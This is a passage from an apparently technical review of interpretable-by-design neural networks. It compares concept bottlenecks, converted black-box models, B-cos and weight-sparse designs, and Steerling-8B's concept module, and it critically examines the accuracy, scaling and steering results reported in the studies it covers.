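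The models differed more in how they responded to corrections. When the artificial label depended on the input only through the concepts, the bottleneck responded much better than the untouched black box, and fine-tuning the black box closed that gap. When the list of concepts was incomplete, the black box outperformed the bottleneck, and it still did after fine-tuning, which also made corrections more effective. The fine-tuned network also outperformed the bottleneck after corrections on the animals and the X-rays. On the X-rays, corrections didn't help the untouched black box at all. They had little effect on the post-hoc bottleneck and sometimes made it worse, which Laguna and colleagues suspect is due to leakage.

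The comparison is unequal. The bottleneck had concept labels for the whole training set, which should have helped it. In another test on the artificial data, both methods had the same small labelled set, and the fine-tuned black box responded far better, even when that set was only 0.5% of the original validation set. But the black box had already learned the task from the full training set, while the bottleneck saw only the small one. A fairer baseline would learn the task from all the data and the concepts from the labelled examples. The black box also got an extra round of training, so the two methods did not use equal compute.

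On the artificial data, the fine-tuned network responded to corrections about as well as the bottleneck, even though its probe predicted the concepts much less accurately, with an AUROC of 0.716 against 0.837. In one of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, too, a good response to corrections didn't require accurate concepts.

### Converting a network for tabular data

Decision trees and short rules are competitive with neural networks on tabular data, the source of most of Rudin's evidence. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, convert a plain neural network for such data. They train the network on its task, then train a sparse autoencoder on its last hidden layer. Finally, they freeze the autoencoder and the rest of the network and retrain the output layer to predict from the autoencoder's reconstruction.

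The autoencoder's decoder and the output layer are both linear, so multiplying their weights gives a single layer that computes each prediction as a weighted sum of autoencoder features. Because predictions pass through the autoencoder, a poor reconstruction would lower accuracy.

The table shows macro F1, which scores each class on both missed cases and false alarms, then averages those scores. XGBoost is a large set of decision trees and counts as a black box. The last column shows the higher of the scores from a single decision tree and logistic regression.

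| Dataset | Plain network | Converted | XGBoost | Best simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 0.796 | 0.795 | 0.815 | 0.787 |
| Customer churn | 0.751 | 0.752 | 0.750 | 0.735 |
| Credit | 0.693 | 0.700 | 0.716 | 0.701 |
| Spam | 0.945 | 0.948 | 0.957 | 0.921 |
| Forest cover | 0.870 | 0.878 | 0.942 | 0.844 |
| Gestures | 0.632 | 0.634 | 0.638 | 0.448 |
| Cars | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.974 | 0.932 |

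The plain network lost essentially no performance when converted. The small gains may come from the extra training of the output layer. On the forest cover data, the gap between neural networks of this kind and XGBoost matters more than the effect of conversion.

The features are harder to interpret than one would expect from the accuracy. Elhadri and colleagues name each feature by searching for a short rule that describes the rows that strongly activate it. One feature in the census data got the rule "not married, aged 37 or under, and below a certain level of education", which covered 61% of those rows. Other published rules for the same dataset covered between 24% and 82%. Some features got no rule but still contributed to predictions, so the descriptions are incomplete even though the sum of the features' contributions is exact. An average prediction used about 3 active features on the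 spam data and 115 on forest cover.

The study used no concept labels and did not include a neural network trained with an interpretable layer from the start. Its results support conversion over keeping the original black box or using a simple model, but they don't show whether training from scratch would have done as well.

### A comparison with equal training

Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, come closest to a fair test of the two routes. A B-cos network replaces the usual weighted sum with:

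output = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) × (ŵ · x)

Here x is the input to a neuron, w its weights, and ŵ is w scaled to length 1. The cosine measures how well the input and weights line up. When B = 1, the first factor disappears and the neuron is linear. When B = 2, a cosine of 0.5 halves the output, so a neuron responds strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights. For any one picture, the whole network reduces to a single matrix that multiplies the pixels and shows how much each part of the picture contributed to the answer. These contributions add up exactly to the network's output if it has no bias terms, the constants that ordinary layers add to their outputs.

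This form of interpretability uses no concept labels and names no concepts, so it can't show whether a network uses "red wing". It does allow a controlled comparison, because the same design can be trained from random weights or from an ordinary trained network. To convert a network, Arya and colleagues set B to 2, remove the biases and fine-tune on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training data).

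The explanations were tested by putting several pictures in a grid and measuring how much of the explanation for a class fell on the picture of that class. For ResNet-18, the score was 21% before conversion, 87% after conversion and 88% for a B-cos network trained from scratch.

Arya and colleagues' main result is that, across 12 networks, conversion gave accuracy 2.5 points higher on average than training from scratch. But the converted networks trained for 180 epochs, 90 of ordinary training and then 90 of fine-tuning, while the others trained for 90. In an appendix, they gave the standard networks and the from-scratch B-cos networks another 90 epochs with the same recipe. The table shows seven of the 12 networks, with the vision transformers (ViTs) in order of size from tiny to large.

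| Network, 180 epochs | Standard | Converted | B-cos from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 71.0% | 71.5% | 68.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.8% | 76.5% | 75.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 76.1% | 76.3% | 73.8% |
| ViT-Ti | 72.1% | 69.3% | 63.7% |
| ViT-S | 76.4% | 75.2% | 72.5% |
| ViT-B | 75.8% | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| ViT-L | 75.7% | 75.5% | 75.6% |

Over all 12, the converted networks average 0.7 points below the standard ones and the from-scratch networks 2.2 points below. Equal training therefore shrinks the advantage of conversion from 2.5 points to about 1.4. The advantage also depends on size, and it disappears for the four largest transformers, where the networks trained from scratch are within about half a point of the standard ones. If that pattern continued in larger models, the choice between converting and training from scratch would hardly affect accuracy, but four image networks are weak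 evidence for that.

The reported time savings also leave out the time spent training the black box. Among the converted networks that matched the accuracy of a from-scratch network, conversion was 5.2 times faster on average. The fastest cases took 10 epochs, compared with 90 for training from scratch. Including the original training raises those 10 epochs to 100, so conversion saves compute only when the black box already exists or has other uses.

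Better starting weights helped, up to a point. A ResNet-50 whose original training was longer and more elaborate fell from 80.9% to 77.3% accuracy after conversion. Most of that drop was due to the fine-tuning recipe, because the unconverted network also fell to 77.7% when Arya and colleagues fine-tuned it the same way. Conversion can therefore lose some of the accuracy gained from longer pretraining for reasons unrelated to interpretability.

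Converting CLIP using pictures from ImageNet had a similar effect. Its accuracy at matching pictures with written class names fell only from 60% to 59% on ImageNet, but it fell from 54% to 37% on models of car and from 35% to 21% on traffic signs. The converted model kept nearly all its accuracy on the kind of pictures used for fine-tuning but lost some of the breadth that makes a pretrained model worth reusing.

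### When should the constraint begin?

The main argument against conversion is that early training determines much of what a network represents, so a constraint should help more while the representations are still forming. An argument for waiting is that early in training a network hasn't yet learned the features that concepts could attach to, and a network that learns the task and concepts together may satisfy both objectives with a shortcut.

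Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, tested several schedules. They extract concept directions from a network, much as Yuksekgonul and colleagues do, but use them during training. Their simplest penalty is:

penalty = 1 − cos(activations, projection of the activations onto the concept directions)

It is zero when the activations lie in the space that the concept directions span. The network changes as it trains, so directions computed at the start may become outdated. The researchers compared fixed directions with directions recomputed at various intervals.

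They also compared three training schedules. The static schedule keeps the concept penalty's weight constant, and the dynamic schedule raises it during training. The three-stage schedule trains the network on the task alone, then on the concept penalty alone, and finally fine-tunes only the layers above the constrained layer on the task.

The test task was to detect squares in artificial pictures. Squares always came with diagonal stripes in the 300 training pictures but not in the test pictures, so a ResNet-18 that had learned the stripes would fail. A strong penalty applied from the start of training, with directions computed only at the start, gave the best results. Recomputing the directions frequently made training unstable, probably because it kept changing the target. The static and dynamic schedules did about equally well, and the three-stage schedule did significantly worse than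 the static one.

This result favours early constraints, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The middle stage of the three-stage schedule has no task loss, so the network can lose what it had learned, and the last stage can't repair the frozen layers. In a 20-epoch run, starting the penalty late also leaves fewer epochs for it to take effect. Every schedule began with a network pretrained on ImageNet, so even the early constraint was applied after most general visual features had formed. The outcome measured was resistance to a misleading cue, which is useful but doesn't show whether people can understand the concepts.

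The two approaches ranked in the opposite order on real photographs of the retina. Corbetta and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect diabetic eye disease and tested it on five datasets from other sources. They report balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Same source | Average of five other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.8% | 57.2% |
| With concept penalty | 94.7% | 58.3% |
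| Post-hoc bottleneck with residual | 96.4% | 59.8% |
| Both | 95.2% | 61.2% |

On the new sources, the post-hoc bottleneck did better than the penalty, and combining the two did best. The bottleneck also lost less performance than the penalty on the original source. All four models did poorly outside their own dataset, so none is a reliable diagnostic tool. With artificial markers added to the training pictures, the penalty made several other networks more robust, but it also lowered an Inception-v3's accuracy on unmarked pictures from 79.7% to 66.3%.

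The B-cos results are evidence against constraining a network early, since the smaller networks did better when ordinary training came first. The two findings are compatible because the constraints differ. B-cos restricts how neurons respond but leaves the network free to represent anything, so it can be added after the network has learned useful features. A concept penalty affects which information the network keeps, so it may come too late if ordinary training has already discarded a concept.

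Laguna and colleagues' probes suggest how often a black box loses concept information. On the animals, a probe on the black box predicted the concepts almost as well as the concept bottleneck did, with an AUROC of 0.991 against 0.993. The two were also level on the chest X-rays, although the bottleneck did better on a measure that is more sensitive to rare findings. On the artificial data, the black box had lost much of the information, and the probe scored 0.716 against the bottleneck's 0.837. Fine-tuning the whole network on both task and concepts raised the score to 0.784, closing about half the gap with only the small labelled set. A developer can therefore run a probe before choosing a route. If it predicts the concepts well, a frozen backbone will probably be enough. If it predicts them badly, conversion has to retrain the early layers and loses some of its advantage over training from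 scratch.

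## Can a language model be pretrained on named concepts without falling behind?

A bird classifier needs a few dozen concepts, but a general language model needs concepts for almost anything it might write about. Early concept bottleneck language models avoided this problem by covering only narrow tasks. Madsen and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues (2025), who used ChatGPT to list concepts for film reviews, Yelp reviews and news stories. The news list had categories such as sport, business and technology. These lists are easy to check, but they don't cover most of what a general model writes.

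Concept supervision can also come later in training and without a bottleneck. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Concept Training for Human-Aligned Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to predict any word that fits the meaning. After "this website is safe to", for example, "browse", "visit" and "navigate" all count as correct. The loss is:

total loss = (1 − λ) × next-token loss + λ × concept loss

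The concept loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability the model gives to the acceptable words. Another Llama model chose those words, so the method needed no human labels.

With λ at 0.25 or 0.5, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose by less than one point across all tokens. From a starting perplexity of 10, a one-point rise would add about 0.1 nats to the loss. Perplexity fell by more than five points on nouns, verbs and adjectives. The concept loss applied only to those words, so some of the gain may come from giving them extra weight in training.

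The fine-tuned models also matched human judgements of word similarity more closely. But a "concept" here is a set of interchangeable words in the output, and the model has no internal variable that a person could read or change.

Steerling-8B had such variables from the start of pretraining. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

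### Labelling a trillion tokens

Guide Labs first needed concept labels for more than a trillion tokens of text. Its labelling system, Atlas, began with 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic writing, mathematics and code. It split them into 44 million chunks, most about a paragraph long. A language model with 24 billion parameters then gave each chunk 10 to 15 short tags, such as "fishing techniques".

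This produced about 14 million different tags. Atlas grouped tags with similar meanings into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. The language model named the rest, and Atlas merged near-duplicates until 33,732 concepts remained. About 38% of them concern science and 8% medicine.

A much smaller model learned to assign these concepts and labelled all 11 billion chunks of the training text. Once the concept list existed, this labelling took an estimated 2% to 3% of the compute used to train Steerling-8B, assuming the usual two operations per parameter per token.

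The labels lost some accuracy at each step. A judge model rated how well they fitted their chunks on a scale from 1 to 5. The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts derived from them 3.50, and the smaller model's labels only 2.94. Madsen and colleagues count a rating of 2 as a success, although the judge's instructions describe a 2 as a tangential connection or a surface-level mention.

Nine annotators also judged whether the concepts made sense to people, using lists of words that were unusually common in chunks with a given concept. In 55% of responses, they found a recognisable concept, and in 17% they found the list incoherent. In a blind test on 34 concepts, annotators rated Atlas's names 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names other people had written. Their ratings are good evidence for the names, but don't show that the labels are attached to the right passages, because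 the annotators saw only word lists.

### How the concept module splits a prediction

Most language models write from left to right, one token at a time. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens, starting with each block fully masked and filling it in step by step. Guide Labs chose this design partly because training with masks lets a user estimate how much a word in the prompt matters by comparing its effect with that of a mask.

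For each token, the model's 32 layers produce a list of 4,096 numbers called the hidden state. An ordinary model passes this list straight to its output layer. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

hidden state = known part + unknown part + residual

To compute the known part, a small network takes the hidden state as input and gives each of the 33,732 named concepts a strength between 0 and 1. Each concept has a learned direction, another list of 4,096 numbers. The known part is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its concept's strength. The unknown part works the same way, with 101,196 unlabeled concepts. The residual is the hidden state minus both parts.

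The output layer is linear, so the score for each possible token splits in the same way:

score = (known part · w) + (unknown part · w) + (residual · w)

Here w is the token's list of output weights. Suppose the hidden state is (4, 3), the known part is (2, 1) and the unknown part is (1.5, 1). The residual is then (0.5, 1). A token with w = (1, 2) scores 10, of which 4 comes from known concepts, 3.5 from unknown concepts and 2.5 from the residual.

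This split is exact whatever the known part is. If the module produced a meaningless known part of (−3, 5), the residual would become (5.5, −3) and the score would still be 10. Exactness is therefore no evidence that the concepts are meaningful or that they account for much of the prediction, both of which depend on training.

Training combined four losses with equal weight. The language-modelling loss penalises wrong predictions of masked tokens. The concept loss penalises wrong concept strengths, but the labels apply to whole chunks, so it first works out the probability that a concept appears at least once:

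chunk probability = 1 − (1 − k₁) × (1 − k₂) × … × (1 − kₙ)

The k values are the concept's strengths at the chunk's masked tokens. Strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give a chunk probability of 0.64.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to match what is left of the hidden state after subtracting the correct known concepts, which pushes the residual towards zero. The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts, to stop the unknown concepts from duplicating the known ones.

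During pretraining, the reconstruction and independence losses changed only the network that computes the unknown concepts, not the 32 layers underneath. The unknown concepts therefore resemble the features of an autoencoder that learns alongside the model. As *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes, Guide Labs also names these concepts after training, by looking at the tokens each one promotes most.

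Two further measures encourage the model to use its concepts. The developers applied dropout to the residual, randomly removing 10% of it in pretraining and 30% later. They also replaced the predicted known part with one computed from the labels, every time at first and half the time later in pretraining. This leaves less opportunity for leakage, because concept strengths set by the labels can't carry hidden information.

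In a trial with a smaller model, the developers phased out this replacement completely. Performance didn't change, but a rating of how well each concept's most promoted tokens matched its name was about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when they kept using the labels half the time.

### What the controlled comparison measured

To measure whether and by how much the concept module raises loss, Madsen and colleagues trained left-to-right and diffusion models, each with and without the module, on the same data. For each of these four families, they chose four compute budgets, trained four to six sizes of model at each budget, and estimated the lowest loss achievable with that budget.

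They then fitted a power law, with no floor, to those four lowest losses. They estimated the floor with a second formula, fitted to all the runs. In the table, the size and data exponents describe how fast the best model size and amount of training text grow with compute, and the loss exponent describes how fast loss falls.

| Family | Size exponent | Data exponent | Loss exponent | Floor in nats (90% interval) |
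|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 0.528 | 0.445 | 0.060 | 1.857 (1.52–1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | 0.621 | 0.524 | 0.070 | 1.193 (0.49–1.59) |
| Diffusion | 0.632 | 0.481 | 0.053 | 2.658 (1.95–2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.686 | 0.374 | 0.072 | 1.942 (0.14–2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module shifts the exponents by a small, fixed amount and that the penalty doesn't grow with scale. Guide Labs' earlier post, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, called interpretability a "fixed tax".

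But with a fixed difference between the exponents, the gap in loss changes as compute grows. The concept models' loss falls faster, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers it relative to the ordinary models' loss by about 2% for left-to-right models and 4% for diffusion models. If those trends continued, the concept models would eventually reach a lower loss than the ordinary ones.

It is equally odd that the fit for diffusion models with concepts predicts a loss of 2.61 at the compute used for Steerling-8B, when the fitted floor for ordinary diffusion models is 2.658. On these fits, no amount of compute would bring an ordinary model down to 2.61. The concept module might help a little, but it is more likely that the data can't determine the floors precisely, as their wide intervals also suggest.

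Madsen and colleagues plausibly attribute the steep slopes to the concept library, which raises the loss of the small models and so makes the improvement with scale look faster than it is. Every concept model, large or small, carries the full library. In the smallest, the module makes up 89% of the parameters and, by their formula, uses about two-thirds of the compute per token. At 8 billion parameters, it makes up 4% of the parameters and uses about 3% of the compute.

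If this explanation is right, we can't use the fitted slopes to predict how much the module would reduce a large model's performance, because part of each slope comes from the shrinking burden of the library. Nobody knows how much of the gap would remain once that burden became negligible. The gap could level off, disappear or start to grow again. The exponents and floors also don't give the size of the gap at any particular budget.

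The experiment is also limited by its range of compute. The budgets for the concept models ran from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of 31. Those for the ordinary models covered a factor of 17 and stopped at 10²⁰. Both ranges are well short of the three orders of magnitude that Madsen and colleagues describe. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times the largest budget in the comparison. Training an ordinary 8-billion-parameter diffusion model on the same text would be the most direct test, but Madsen and colleagues report no such model.

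Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72 nats, 0.11 above the prediction. With a loss exponent of 0.072 and no floor, closing that gap would take about 1.8 times the compute. Some of the gap may come from faults in the training run unrelated to concepts. Still, a forecast that is off by 4% is too inaccurate to confirm that the module raises loss by only 1% or 2%.

### Does interpretability improve with scale?

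The same experiment tracked four measures of interpretability. Concept loss measures errors in detecting concepts, and independence loss measures overlap between the known and unknown parts. Concept contribution is the share of the output score that comes from the known and unknown parts together, ignoring plus and minus signs. Alignment is a judge model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens a concept promotes match its name.

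All four improved with compute in both kinds of model. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models were better at detecting concepts and keeping the two parts separate, while more training text mainly improved alignment.

The table compares Steerling-8B after its second stage of training with forecasts based on the smaller models. One forecast uses only total compute, and the other uses model size and the amount of data separately.

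| Measure | Forecast from compute | Forecast from size and data | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Alignment (higher is better) | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

Guide Labs describes the independence loss as better than predicted. It was lower than the forecast based on compute alone, but about two and a half times the more detailed forecast, which fitted the small models better. Instruction tuning later raised the independence loss to 2.863.

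The low concept loss is weak evidence that the model has learned to detect concepts, because almost all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given chunk. If about eight are present, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same tiny probability would also score about 0.002. *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' post announcing the model, reports better evidence, an AUROC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text.

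Training directly rewarded improvement on the first three measures, so those trends mainly show that the training worked as intended. Alignment is more informative because pretraining didn't directly reward it. It peaked near 4 in the first third of Steerling-8B's pretraining, then fell to 3.73.

### Steerling-8B against other open models

Steerling-8B was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on another 150 billion in a "mid-training" stage with more mathematics and code. The table compares its average percentage scores on standard tests with those of open models of similar size released between 2023 and 2025.

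| Model | Base model, seven tests | Instruction-tuned, six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other base models average 57.8, about 6 points more than Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues emphasise that each of these models used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

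Steerling-8B's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek depends on one test, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K. Steerling-8B scored 44.4% on it, against 13.1% for LLaMA2 and 17.4% for DeepSeek. Without GSM8K, Steerling-8B averages 52.9, below LLaMA2's 54.0 and DeepSeek's 54.6. Its GSM8K score was 14.0% before mid-training, so the lead mostly reflects the data used in that stage.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the concept module, because too much else differs. Steerling-8B was trained with less compute, which would have lowered its scores with or without concepts. Only about 100 billion tokens of its pretraining text were mathematics or code. LLaDA, another diffusion model, scores 10 points higher, which suggests that diffusion alone doesn't explain the gap, but LLaDA also had more compute and different data.

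Steerling-8B's developers also made the mistake of gradually raising the average share of masked tokens from 20% to 80% during pretraining, which left the model with little text to learn from towards the end. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, peaked around the middle of the run and then fell by about a quarter.

Training for another 10 billion tokens from the final checkpoint confirmed the cause. MMLU rose from 29.8% to 41.6% when masking rates were spread evenly, but fell to 28.0% with heavy masking. The choice of masking rates, which is unrelated to concepts, made a difference of almost 14 points.

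In an earlier trial on a smaller model, the faulty schedule had done slightly better. This is a reason for caution about the concept module too, since the evidence that it barely reduces performance also comes from small models.

### What the residual is worth

Madsen and colleagues trained a model without the residual, with 1.5 billion parameters outside the concept module. The loss was higher from the first tokens and stayed higher. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending from four, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing would score 25%, so leaving out the residual nearly halved the model's advantage over guessing.

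A strict bottleneck therefore hurt performance considerably, even with about 100,000 unlabelled concepts to supplement the named ones. It might do less harm without a restriction the developers added to save memory. They confined the directions of all the unlabelled concepts to a space of 256 dimensions, while the hidden state had 2,304. Without a residual, only the named concepts could supply anything outside that space. In a separate trial that kept the residual, removing the restriction raised concept contribution from about 0.80 to 0.90.

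Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several tests. This is compatible with the smaller model's result, because the smaller model was trained without a residual. Steerling-8B had one available most of the time during training, and its unknown part learned to reproduce most of what the residual would otherwise contain. A residual may therefore be more important for training a model than for running it.

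### Do the named concepts affect the output?

Soon after the release, the LessWrong user simulus described the model in *simulus shortform* as a diffusion model with a sparse autoencoder before its output layer, and objected that its concept loss was an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signals that people use to monitor it. The worry is that Steerling-8B could look interpretable while its named concepts have no causal effect on its output.

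The objection is wrong if taken literally, because each concept, unlike a probe on an ordinary network, adds a term to every token's score. If someone changes a concept's strength and leaves the other parts alone, the scores change by a predictable amount.

However, the other parts must stay the same. If the model recalculated the residual after the change, the residual would cancel that change exactly. When nobody intervenes, the three parts always add up to the original hidden state, so the split doesn't affect the output. The module also reads its concepts only after all 32 layers have run, so it describes their result without constraining how they reach it. Weight-sparse transformers constrain the layers themselves by keeping only a small fraction of their connections.

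Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and don't claim that people can understand the whole model. But the earlier company post made too strong a claim when it described the module as a bottleneck that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts", because the model also has a residual and three unlabelled concepts for every named one.

A stronger version of the objection is that the named concepts might contribute little. Concept contribution was 0.876 after mid-training and 0.893 after instruction tuning, but this measure combines the known (named) concepts with unknown ones. The unknown part learns to rebuild whatever the known part leaves out, so the figure could be high even if the named concepts contributed almost nothing. Removing the residual is a weak test for the same reason.

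Ignoring plus and minus signs can also inflate the share credited to concepts. Suppose the known concepts add 10 to a token's score, the unknown concepts subtract 10 and the residual adds 1. The concepts get 95% of the credit (20 of 21), even though they cancel out and the net score comes entirely from the residual.

A more revealing test would be to remove the unknown part and the residual, then measure how well the model predicts from named concepts alone. Another would be to train the same model with shuffled concept labels. If the model trained on shuffled labels performed just as well and had a similar concept contribution, neither figure could be evidence that the names matter.

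Steering gives more direct evidence. Madsen and colleagues steer the model towards a concept by adding the concept's direction to the hidden state in several of the later layers. They tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts and compared it with prompting (putting the concept's name and description in the prompt). A judge model gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either score is low.

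| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after pretraining | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompting, after pretraining | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

The concept directions clearly affect what the model writes. Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but it made the text worse, and prompting had a slightly higher combined score. The prompting result comes from the weaker, pretrained model, so prompting the mid-trained model might have widened prompting's lead.

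After pretraining, about a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model never being steered during training. During mid-training, they therefore added four short phases in which they injected a concept's direction into the model. One extra loss rewarded the model for activating that concept, and another for predicting words typical of it. In a smaller trial, these phases improved steering and left scores on other tests almost unchanged.

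A model pretrained to name its concepts still needed separate training to be reliably controllable through them. The new losses also make steering a less independent test, because they reward much the same behaviour that the judge scores.

Steering also doesn't show that the model relies on its named concepts when nobody is steering it, since adding a direction to the later layers of an ordinary language model can change its output too. The advantage of Steerling-8B is that its directions already have names, so nobody has to search for them after training.

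*Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside study, tested whether such interventions are useful in practice. It used medical tasks to test several methods on Steerling-8B and an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. For Steerling-8B, it replaced the predicted strengths of concepts with chosen values. The paper concludes that such methods cannot correct the models' errors. However, it describes all 33,732 of Steerling-8B's concepts as medical, when only about 8% are, so this general-purpose library may have lacked the distinctions the tasks needed.

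## What do sparse designs without named concepts cost?

Guide Labs needed a list of named concepts before it could pretrain Steerling-8B. Other researchers work without a list. They constrain the network's structure, for instance by allowing each neuron only a few connections, and work out what its parts do after training. This saves labelling work, but the parts may not match anything a person can name. The penalty ranges from nothing measurable to a thousandfold increase in compute.

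### Why ordinary neurons are hard to read

Most of these designs aim to reduce superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses superposition to explain why a single neuron may respond to cat heads, paws and the fronts of cars. A layer with 1,000 neurons can hold only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If most features are inactive most of the time, overlapping features seldom interfere with each other, so the network can store more of them.

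Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores three features, along directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU then correctly leaves only the first. If the first two features are active together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which still show which features are present, but at half strength. The layer can therefore store three features in two neurons, with occasional errors. However, anyone who inspects a single neuron sees a mixture of features.

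If superposition helps a network, then removing it should hurt. Elhage and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, tested this on transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with MLP layers, which process each token separately. In the MLP layers, they replaced the usual activation function with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

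SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest numbers. Multiplying each number by its share leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size. This weakens a feature spread over several neurons much more than one that has a neuron to itself.

Models that changed only the activation function, to SoLU, performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. Adding a normalisation step after SoLU to rescale the activations to a standard size removed the gap. In blinded tests, people could quickly find a clear explanation for 60% of the neurons in the resulting models, compared with 35% in ordinary models, although the gain was smaller in the largest models.

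The normalisation may have restored performance by partly undoing the constraint. When SoLU shrinks a feature spread over many neurons, the normalisation that follows can enlarge it again. Elhage and colleagues found evidence that this happens. The people who judged the neurons saw the activations before normalisation. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU makes some features easier to understand and others harder, but still thought it worthwhile.

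### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) constrained the weights instead, leaving the network with few connections. A feature spread over many neurons takes many connections to read, so this constraint favors keeping each feature in one place.

After every training step, the method keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring sign, and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps starts at 100% and falls over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The optimiser still calculates updates for the zeroed weights, so a removed connection can return. A milder rule keeps the largest quarter of the activations.

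The models learned to predict Python code. To test how easily people could untangle them, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible next tokens, such as whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a string. They then looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do each task. Every node (a neuron, or a channel that carries information between layers) gets an on–off switch, and a training procedure sets the switches to minimise:

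task loss + penalty × number of nodes left on

Switching a node off freezes its activation at its average over the training data. The target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. A circuit's size is the number of nonzero weights between its nodes.

Circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without the sparsity constraint) with the same pretraining loss. Deleting only the circuit for a task severely damaged performance on that task.

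The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine in this circuit.

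A circuit for nested lists led to a more demanding test. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a high average indicates a list within a list. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists wrongly, and it did, even with the whole network running. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is good evidence that the explanation was right, but the researchers fully worked through only three circuits. They chose these because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

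Gao and colleagues also measured how circuit size trades off against pretraining loss. With the total number of weights fixed, zeroing more of them made circuits smaller but raised the loss. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made circuits smaller and lowered the loss, because training could spread the same number of connections over more neurons. More training data lowered the loss but generally made circuits larger.

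### What weight sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. If the scaling exponent of 0.06 from language modelling applied here, a sparse model's loss would be 32% to 51% higher than that of a dense model with the same compute.

Part of this penalty comes from hardware. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units built for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built chips couldn't close the gap, because the wiring that sends each weight to its own destination takes up space. Training also requires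 calculating updates for all the weights to decide which ones to keep.

Size is a separate problem. The team struggled to keep models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights interpretable, and even the smallest GPT-2 has 124 million weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, describes both problems as current.

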